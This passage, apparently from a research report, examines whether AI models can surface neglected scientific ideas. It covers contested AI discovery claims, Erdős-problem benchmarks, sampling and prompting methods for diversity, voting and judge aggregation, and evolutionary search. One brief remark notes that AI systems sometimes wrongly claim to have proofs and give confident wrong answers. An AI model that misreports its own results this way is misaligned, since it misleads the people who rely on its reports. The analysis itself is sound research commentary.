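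Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was essentially his own unpublished finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of *New York Times* reporting, he says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year ago. He says they identified it using the same data from a 2022 experiment that Claude had supposedly located by itself.

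Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists had no access to those conversations. Mestre doesn't claim that the company took his work deliberately. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says his material may somehow have reached the model in training, but he finds it more plausible that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes a similar point about guidance, noting that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

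The two groups may also have simply noticed the same thing in the same public data. Yoon and colleagues support this with records of the agents' work, in which Claude reads the DNA directly and remarks on the repeats. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence about how the agent spotted the pattern, but it comes from the company whose claim is in dispute, and it doesn't entirely rule out that earlier exposure made the agent more likely to treat the pattern as important. An outsider could learn more by running the same search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first uploaded his drafts.

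Whoever deserves the credit, the finding went beyond expert opinion rather than against it, since no biologist had argued that these phages lacked such repeats. The pattern was present in existing DNA sequences but not in anything people had written about them. Only further experiments can show what the system is for. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota calls the results very interesting but preliminary, and points out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. The results had not been peer reviewed when they were announced.

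The case gives some evidence about judgement. Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family, but Claude had to decide what counted as interesting, which the unit distance problem never required. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London calls this a real shift from asking a model to analyse a given dataset. Finkelstein compares it to looking for a needle in a haystack, where agents can quickly follow many leads that go nowhere.

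### Two problems out of 68

Reports of a success rarely mention those leads. OpenAI ran its model on a collection of Erdős problems, not just unit distances, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Model Disproves Unit Distance Problem, Overturning 80-Year Assumption*. Litt says the best autonomous mathematics so far has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Suppose one company tries 600 problems and solves six, while another tries twelve and solves six. If both announce only their successes, the public can't tell that the first system succeeds 1% of the time and the second succeeds half the time.

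Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tried to supply the missing number. It asked Bloom to choose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had an offline library of mathematics papers but no internet access, and a solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean and a program accepted it. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, one by proof and one by counterexample. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

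Two out of 68 is about 3%. If the problems were a random sample of similar ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4% and 10%, but Bloom picked them for their difficulty from 652 that were open. The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. OpenAI's model would very probably have failed it on the unit distance problem, because the proof would have needed 1.2 million lines of Lean, which could not be written for $300.

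In further attempts with more money and different set-ups, Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five, at a cost of over $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts on the remaining problems produced no solutions. This suggests that most of the problems were beyond the system's reach at this budget, and that its failures were usually not due to bad luck on a single try.

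That boundary has moved quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. This figure counts solutions by any human or machine, with any budget and any number of attempts, so it isn't a success rate comparable to the 2 out of 68. But it means that the September run was a poor guide to what the best system could do with more resources even a few weeks later.

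### What a list of successes leaves out

*About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes results such as the unit distance disproof as an "existence proof", which seems the right term. A single verified case refutes the claim that a system whose training began with next-token prediction can never reach a correct result that experts had rejected. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a strong example because the experts say they believed the conjecture was true.

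A list of such cases can't establish how often they occur. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that the earlier successes don't amount to a systematic study, and Wood warns that a published proof doesn't show all the times an AI wrongly claimed to have one. A mathematician with a proof checker can easily discard wrong proofs, but for someone asking about a disputed treatment, the number of confident wrong answers matters as much as the occasional right one.

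Publicity probably also distorts what sort of success people hear about, because a model that overturns an 80-year-old belief makes a better story than one that confirms what everybody expected. In Epoch AI's full set of attempts, which wasn't selected for news value, three of the five solutions were proofs and two were disproofs. Five is far too few to show whether models are better at proofs or disproofs, and a disproof needn't contradict what specialists believed, but the mix is a reminder that the famous examples are not typical.

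Accounts of these results also tend to leave out how the question was chosen. After OpenAI announced in the summer that Astra had solved ten open problems, people gave one of them to Sol and Fable in their ordinary chat interfaces, and both solved it. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that the barrier is often just asking the right question. But those later users knew that a model could solve the problem, which is a valuable hint. In all four of the main cases, people chose the problem or at least the field, so none of them shows a model selecting a consensus to re-examine without being prompted.

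The cases also don't show what next-token prediction contributes, because all of these systems had post-training, and the co-scientist and the enzyme search also used many agents and had people review the output. Astra's 66 failures don't show that prediction suppresses minority ideas, because people also fail to solve hard problems. To separate the causes, researchers would have to test versions of one model from different stages of training on the same problems with the same budget. The problems would have to include both true and false conjectures that specialists believed.

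## Drawing out rare answers by sampling and prompting

A user who suspects that a model's default answer is merely the orthodox one can ask again, change the sampling settings or reword the question. These methods differ in how much the user has to know beforehand. A user can ask the same question thousands of times without knowing the missing idea, but must have heard of Wegener to ask for the best case for his theory.

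### Asking the same question many times

Suppose that a neglected idea has probability p of appearing in any one answer. If the answers are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the idea appears once in 10,000 answers, a user has a 63% chance of seeing it in 10,000 samples and a 95% chance in about 30,000. At 500 tokens each, those 30,000 answers would fill more than a hundred long books, and the user would still have to recognise the right one. An idea with a probability of one in a trillion would take about 3 trillion samples for the same 95% chance, which is not feasible.

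A user can't tell from failed samples alone whether an idea is rare or absent. If it doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, its probability could be zero or as high as 0.3%. The facts that never appeared in 1,000 answers in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues could have been either rare or absent.

A model's coverage is the share of problems it solves at least once in a given number of attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250. The much smaller Gemma 2B solved 0.02% of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Coverage often grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

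This steady growth comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. If a model solves one problem in 1% of attempts and another in 0.01%, it will probably solve the first within a few hundred attempts and the second only after thousands. The average can therefore keep rising even if more attempts would never solve a particular problem.

### Whether reinforcement learning widens coverage

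Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems lets a model reach new solutions or only makes it find the old ones sooner. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained this way. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. They concluded that the training mostly made the models favour solutions they could already produce, and that the models lost the ability to produce some others.

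An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and the other four in 0.01%. With one attempt per problem, training raises the expected share of problems solved from 2% to 54%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would be expected to solve 99% of the problems and the trained model 61%.

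In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on more varied tasks, and on some of these it succeeded where the base model had failed in every attempt. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that a base model given hundreds of attempts sometimes reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models did better than the base models. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash* that although reinforcement learning made some new correct answers reachable, it generally put more out of reach.

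Sampling can't settle part of the dispute, because no finite number of failures proves that the base model's probability was zero. That part also matters little in practice, since raising a solution's probability from one in ten million to one in ten is as useful as creating it. The losses are more relevant to neglected ideas. They seem to depend on the training method. In the experiment on Olmo 3 by Karouzos and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone left 93% of the base model's variety. All these results concern problems with known answers, so they don't show what happens to minority positions on disputed questions.

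### Raising the temperature

When asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile". Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce *Sampling More, Getting Less*, a study of 14 models that investigates why raising the temperature is a poor remedy for such repetition. They took partly written answers, tried many possible next tokens, and let the model complete each version by greedy decoding. Another language model then judged whether the result made sense.

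Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that tokens leading to sensible answers were scattered among tokens leading to nonsense, even far down the model's probability ranking. A few sensible tokens had most of the probability, and the rest shared a long tail with the bad ones. A higher temperature moves probability into that tail, but much of it goes to nonsense. Developers often try to prevent this by discarding every token below a certain rank or probability. No cutoff worked well in the study, because a strict one discards many sensible tokens and a loose one lets in too many bad ones. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking sensible tokens first.

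The damage accumulates over an answer. If each token has a 1% chance of ruining the text, a 100-token answer has only a 37% chance of staying intact. A strict cutoff avoids this but also excludes some sensible answers. If it removes a tenth of the sensible continuations at each of 20 points, only 12% of the sensible answers remain reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that the reachable share shrinks exponentially with the number of such points.

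Their judge assessed whether answers were sensible but did not check whether they were true. A fluent defence of the expanding Earth hypothesis would have counted as much as one of continental drift, so even a perfect cutoff would recover wrong minority views along with right ones.

### Why raters' tastes narrow the answers

Asking for several answers in one request increases variety without making each token more random. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present the best-known version of this method in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that assistants repeat themselves because people who compare answers prefer familiar text, and preference training turns this typicality bias into a narrower range of outputs.

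To test for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated each answer's probability under two base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Its odds of doing so rose by 42% under one base model and 47% under the other for each standard deviation of difference in probability.

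In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't match those answers for correctness, and in one collection the judgements came from GPT-4 rather than people. Even in HelpSteer, the more familiar answers may have been clearer, which is a good reason to prefer them.

The derivation starts by splitting the reward for an answer into its real quality, r_true, and a bonus for typicality, α log π. Here π is the answer's probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. As in the earlier formula, ideal preference training multiplies π by exp(r/β), with r as the total reward and β as the strength of the penalty. Since exp(α log π/β) equals π^(α/β), the trained probability is proportional to

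π^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true/β).

Among answers of equal quality, the second factor is the same, so training raises each probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature of whole answers. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a view with a 10% share falls to 1.2%.

The algebra is right, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 and 0.65 from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an estimate of 0.57 becomes an α of about 0.003 in the formula, and β would have to be that small for the exponent to reach 2.

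Preference training also didn't cause the largest loss of variety in their own test. They asked different versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to continue poems, and scored the variety of the results from 0% to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after preference training. Raters' preferences between answers can explain only the second drop.

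### Asking for answers with their probabilities

The prompting method doesn't depend on that explanation. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In the full prompt, the model must return several responses with their probabilities, sampled either from the whole distribution or from its tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10. The user can repeat the request to collect more responses.

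Zhang and colleagues reason that a model with collapsed outputs gives the most typical response to any request. If the request is for one joke, the model gives the most typical joke, but if it is for a distribution of jokes, the model should give a varied set with plausible weights. They prove that such a set could exactly reproduce the base model's probabilities, assuming the model writes suitable weights.

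The table compares this method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The first row gives the average share of valid answers that appeared in 100 responses to questions such as "Name a US state". The other rows give people's ratings of how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
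|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Variety of jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Variety of stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Variety of poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |

Verbalized Sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting did, according to an automatic measure. In one case, five ordinary requests for a joke about cars all produced the same pun about a fork in the road, while Verbalized Sampling produced five different jokes. For factual questions and jokes, though, most of the gain came from asking for a list of answers. Also asking for their probabilities made more difference for stories and poems.

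*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for probabilities along with the answers worked about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid ones and the request with probabilities covered 87.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain request covered 92.4% and the request with probabilities covered 93.8%.

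More variety doesn't necessarily bring more correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested 300 factual questions, each with a single right answer. The right answer appeared among five ordinary responses 43.0% of the time and among five from Verbalized Sampling 44.8% of the time. This supports their claim that the added variety doesn't reduce accuracy, but a user hoping for a correct answer that the model rarely gives would have improved their chances by less than two percentage points.

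Users can also request less typical answers by lowering the probability limit in the prompt. On questions with many valid answers, GPT-4.1's coverage peaked at a limit of around 10% and fell slightly at 1%. At lower limits, models often returned nothing. Accuracy also tended to fall as the limit was lowered.

### Whether stated probabilities match real frequencies

If models could state accurately how common each view is, a user could find rare positions without thousands of samples. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking two models to list the US states with their probabilities. They compared the average of ten replies with how often each state's name appeared in some 900 million web documents. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero when distributions are identical, was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for a list that gives every state equal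 weight. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and the test was easy, because the full list of states is famous and a model could guess that populous states appear more often.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) provides broader evidence from behavioural science. It compares a model's description of how a whole population would answer with a tally of many individual answers from the same model. For most general-purpose models, the description was closer to the human data. A model's samples can therefore understate what it has learned about the range of human opinion.

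Models do worse when they give a number for their confidence in their own answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100% and was usually a multiple of five. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), stated probabilities also tended to be overconfident. Estimating the probabilities from repeated samples helped only partly, and GPT-5.4-nano's sampled estimates were more overconfident than its stated ones.

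Consistency isn't evidence of accuracy either. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely a traveller was to choose each airport on a list of 300 in America. The most likely destinations soon stabilised over repeated replies, but different models favoured different airports. For travellers leaving Indianapolis, a single reply from Llama 3.3 70B gave only 19 airports a probability above zero, and 20 replies combined covered 32. If models do the same with theories, a neglected one may be missing from the stated distribution. Even an accurate distribution would show only how common each view is, not how likely it is to be right.

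### Training variety back in

Prompting seems to recover only part of the variety that post-training removes. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had Qwen and Llama models write stories and measured how much the settings, genres, character names and other features varied. Asking for several stories at once increased the variety, but not to the level of the base models. Variety increased with model size among base models but generally decreased with size among assistants. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained more from Verbalized Sampling, but this may be because they had lost more variety in post-training.

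Springer and colleagues found that training on more example answers reduced variety further, and they propose a way to prevent this. During pretraining, they put a short annotation before each document that describes features such as its topic and the people in it. During post-training, the model learns to write a good answer for a given annotation without adjusting its predictions of the annotations themselves. In use, the model first writes an annotation, drawing on the range it learned in pretraining, and then writes an answer to match.

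The method reduced the loss of variety by up to a factor of six. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap to its base model. Only a developer can use the method, because it changes pretraining. An annotation might record which side of a dispute a document takes, but producing varied characters and settings isn't evidence that the method would preserve minority positions.

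Other developers change how the model learns from example answers after pretraining. Skobelev and colleagues mention three such methods, GEM, SED-SFT and TOFU, which modify the training objective to keep answers varied. Their own results suggest that the ordinary objective can be enough if the examples are numerous and varied. For a disputed question, this would require many answers written by dissenters, which are scarce by definition.

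### Asking for a dissenter

A user can also ask directly for a dissenting view, such as one held by a minority of experts, the position of a particular school, or an answer in the style of a named author. Each request changes the text the model continues. A view that seldom follows a plain question may be the usual continuation after its best-known defender's name, so naming Alfred Wegener could raise the chance of an answer defending continental drift more than any safe increase in temperature would.

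Tests of whether models can imitate particular groups have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues cite Argyle and colleagues (2023), who gave a model the social backgrounds of different groups and found that its answers correlated with those of real people in those groups. They also cite Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that models' opinions differed substantially from those of American demographic groups, even when prompts steered the models towards a group. In Huang and colleagues' own airport experiment, changing the traveller's description or circumstances altered the answers less than switching between Llama models of different sizes. Someone looking for a different answer may therefore do better to try another model than another persona.

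A model might imitate scientific schools more easily than demographic groups, because members of a school publish their arguments. But opponents write much of the text about some heterodox authors, so a model might reproduce the opponents' caricature instead of the author's best case.

The main limitation is that the user has to know the view exists. A geologist in 1940 could have asked for Wegener's argument, but nobody in 1985 could have asked for Swanson's argument about fish oil, which he hadn't made yet. A general request for minority views requires less knowledge, but it probably favours the famous ones. It also does nothing to select the correct ones, so an answer might include Mantovani's expanding Earth alongside Wegener's drifting continents.

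A user can ask a model to reason in several languages without knowing which view is missing. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing languages across samples raised the limit on how varied the outputs could be and brought out a broader range of cultural knowledge and values. This might also help with scientific claims that are better known in one language than another. For example, the neglected 1973 article on magnesium and migraine was in German. But broader coverage of cultural values doesn't show that the method would find such an article.

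### Supplying the anomaly

The user can describe an observation that the consensus fails to explain, instead of naming a view. Someone in 1633 who had never heard of Copernicus could have described the phases of Venus and asked what arrangement of the planets would produce them.

Giving the model an observation that favors a rare idea can, in principle, greatly reduce the number of samples needed to find it. Suppose the idea appears once in 10,000 answers, and the observation is 100 times as likely if the idea is right as if the consensus is right. A model that updates its probabilities correctly would then give the idea a probability of about 1%. You would need about 300 samples, instead of 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing it.

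Real models don't always update correctly. The best ones did in the puzzles by Shi and colleagues, but models often failed in the experiment with altered physics. A user who supplies an anomaly also has to pick out the observation that matters, as the researchers did in those tests. Picking it out is often easier than knowing the answer, since scientists may argue about an odd result for decades before anyone explains it.

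An anomaly also supports every theory that can explain it. The phases of Venus fit Brahe's system as well as Copernicus's. Astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 by attributing irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet, so if a user had told a model about Mercury's drift in 1900, another unseen planet, Vulcan, would have been a reasonable explanation for it to propose.

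## Choosing the right answer among rare ones

A correct idea that appears once in 10,000 answers should turn up about three times in 30,000 samples, but someone then has to find those three. Suppose a checker accepts all three and wrongly accepts only 1% of the rest. It would also accept about 300 wrong answers, so about one accepted answer in a hundred would be right.

If a share p of the answers is correct, and the checker accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

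ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

In this example, half of the accepted answers would be right only if the checker accepted no more than one in every 10,000 wrong answers. The rarer the correct idea, the more reliable the checker has to be. Even the poor checker helps, since it reduces 30,000 candidates to about 303. Testing that many is manageable if each takes a few minutes, but not if each needs a clinical trial.

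### Voting among samples

Majority voting, the usual way to choose among many samples, returns the most common answer. It works well when errors are scattered, for the reason Zhang and colleagues give in their voting theorem on chess models. But an answer that appears three times in 30,000 samples can win only if each wrong answer appears fewer than three times.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model to find correct answers that a majority vote would miss. They had the small model Qwen3-1.7B write 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers, then divided the solutions into sets of eight. A second copy of the model, the aggregator, read each set and wrote a final answer, either by adopting one of the solutions or by combining correct steps from several. They trained the aggregator with reinforcement learning,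 rewarding it only when its final answer was correct.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The last row is the percentage of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was correct.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
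| Highest score from a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 56.6 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| Aggregator without training | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Aggregator with training | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| At least one of eight correct | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

Voting beat a single solution every time, but it discarded many correct answers. On AIME 2025, the trained aggregator closed about a quarter of the gap between the vote and the last row. It helped most when the eight solutions disagreed. When trained only on sets in which the majority was wrong, the aggregator hardly improved and solved 46.1% of the AIME 2025 problems. It solved 50.0% when the training data also included one set with a correct majority for every two with a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues mention a similar method by Qi and colleagues that produced only modest gains.

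This is good evidence that a model can learn when to overrule a majority, but the minorities were large. One correct solution in a set of eight makes up at least one-eighth of the set, whereas an idea found once in 10,000 answers would appear in fewer than one such set in a thousand. The aggregator could also follow the steps of each solution, and it learned from problems whose answers the researchers already had.

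Voting does little when a model repeats the same mistake. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested four models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies. One was that parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres introduced fines for lateness. When asked whether something rose, fell or stayed the same, the models were right about the counter-intuitive findings 69% of the time. Taking the majority of ten answers raised this only to 71.9%, which shows that the models' errors were too consistent for voting to correct most of them. The models did no better on the obvious findings (68.2%), so the result doesn't show that counter-intuitive findings are harder for them.

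### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority vote ignores what voters expect others to say. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that uses these expectations. In the main example, people answer yes or no to whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg), then predict what percentage of the others will answer yes. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

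According to RetailWire, a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered no, but the group had predicted that only 23% would. The rule selects "no" because more students chose it than predicted, even though two thirds voted yes.

The rule works here because people who think Philadelphia is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree, while people who know it is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong. Both groups predict a large yes vote, so the actual yes vote is smaller than predicted because some people know about Harrisburg. For Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, more people voted yes than the group had predicted, so the rule picked the majority's answer.

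Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking for these predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions answered by ideal reasoners. On both questions, two thirds of the group say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence, but the right answer is no to the first and yes to the second. Only the predictions differ, averaging an 81% yes vote for the first question and 42% for the second. The actual yes vote is 67% on both, which is below the prediction for the first and above it for the second.

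Across 490 real questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The study also asked art professionals whether artworks had sold for more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying yes, but the majority of the panel said yes only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote in effect counted this shared knowledge once per voter. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of the panel voted for one. A scientific consensus may be overcounted in the same way if most of its supporters rely on the same few observations.

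The rule has weaknesses. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurélien Baillon says that people who have no idea what others think may predict an even split, in which case the surprisingly popular answer is simply the majority's. Prelec and colleagues point out that the rule finds only the best answer given the respondents' evidence, so it can't establish an idea that depends on evidence they lack.

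The method may also fail on a famous dispute. If every geologist in 1930 had known that a tenth of the profession supported continental drift, they would all have predicted 10%, and support would have been no higher than predicted. A false theory can also have more support than people predict, for instance if its supporters are too embarrassed to discuss it in public.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the rule to groups of language models. For each model, the method calculates how likely each possible answer is, given what the other models said. It then selects the answer whose votes most exceed these probabilities. This can help only if some models have information that the others lack, as the people who knew about Harrisburg did. If all the models learned the same mistake from the same sources, the correct answer may get no votes.

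### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. In the opening example, a judge that accepts 1% of wrong answers would let through 300 of them. If a second judge had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first's, only three wrong answers would pass both, and half of the answers accepted by both would be right.

In practice, model judges' mistakes overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If the two judges in the example had the same correlation, both would accept about 65 wrong answers, and only about 4% of the accepted answers would be right.

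A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. However many judges someone added with the same correlation, they would never be worth more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

Better models don't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Switching to a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper type of automatic judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper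 lists several possible causes, including similar training and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct labels, but its data can't distinguish between them.

None of this work concerned neglected ideas, where the judges' mistakes could well overlap more. If most of the text about a theory says it is wrong, training on that text pushes every judge toward rejecting the theory. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the judges share. For neglected ideas, that set would have to include cases in which the usual view was wrong, and those are hard to collect.

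### Search with an automatic checker

On some problems, a program can calculate exactly how good an answer is, without relying on a judge's opinion. Google DeepMind used such programs in FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, and in its successor AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025.

One of FunSearch's problems was to choose as many points as possible from a grid without choosing three in a line. Each of the grid's 6,561 points has eight coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, and lines can wrap around the edges. A language model wrote short functions that gave every point a priority. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest set known before had 496. A computer can check the result in a fraction of a second by taking each of the 130,816 pairs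 of points, working out the one point that would complete their line, and confirming that it isn't in the set.

AlphaEvolve can modify much longer programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that the user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program. The user also typically provides the evaluator, the program that scores each attempt. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system then selects some of the better programs found so far, has a language model alter them, scores the new versions, keeps the best, and repeats. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's 1969 method.

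The system also has ways to prevent one successful approach from taking over. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions developing several populations of programs separately and keeping the best program of each length or complexity. An unusual program can therefore survive for a while even if a conventional one scores higher.

This loop can reach answers that plain sampling practically never would. Suppose a solution requires 20 changes to the starting program, and the model proposes each of these changes once in 1,000 attempts. It would propose all 20 together about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. But if every change improves the score, the loop can find and keep them one at a time, which takes about 20,000 attempts. This advantage disappears if the intermediate steps don't improve the score, as in the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

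Scoring also has to take little time and few resources. If scoring a program takes a second, one processor can score a million of them in under twelve days. Testing whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's disease takes months and dozens of patients, so nobody could search through a million hypotheses that way.

A score that takes little compute is useless if it measures the wrong thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before it reliably guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. An evaluator that wrongly gave a high score to one bad program in 10,000 would produce a hundred false successes in a million attempts, and the loop would then build new programs from them.

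Other groups have since built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### Predicting which ideas will work

When a test is possible but slow, a model might still help by predicting which ideas are worth testing. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and then ran them. Five models predicted the new scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes in score. Bansal and colleagues estimate that choosing the idea it ranked highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best available idea. They found no sign that models favoured their own ideas.

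They also report that all five models underestimated large changes. When the score improved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. Any forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions less extreme than the outcomes, so these underestimates need not reflect a bias against dramatic results. With an R² of 0.49, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have predicted an improvement of only about one standard deviation in those cases, so Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

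### Forecasting published and unpublished results

The closest evidence on ideas that later proved right comes from backtests, which test modern models on results that appeared after their training data ended. These models have learned from much more text than historical-cutoff models, but most of the results are too recent to have changed anyone's mind.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), by Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, introduced BrainBench, a test in which each question presents two versions of a recent neuroscience abstract, the original and one with an altered finding. Human experts chose the version they thought was real. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the one the model predicted better, as the model's answer. The models did better than the experts, and both were more often right when they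 were more confident.

This scoring method is a poor test of whether a model can anticipate a result that goes against the literature. It rewards a model for assigning a higher probability to the true result than to the false one, which is easiest when the true result fits what earlier papers reported. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. So a model can do well by learning patterns in scientific text, without processing it in anything like the way people do.

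Models have also done well at predicting the results of experiments on people. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the responses of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects and remained accurate for unpublished studies. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 119 experts on one large experiment. The correlations were 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts. Where experts predict results this well, a model can match them without departing from the consensus.

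In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of trials. She gave them economists' preregistered plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. For 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021 squared standard deviations. Always predicting no effect gave an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035.

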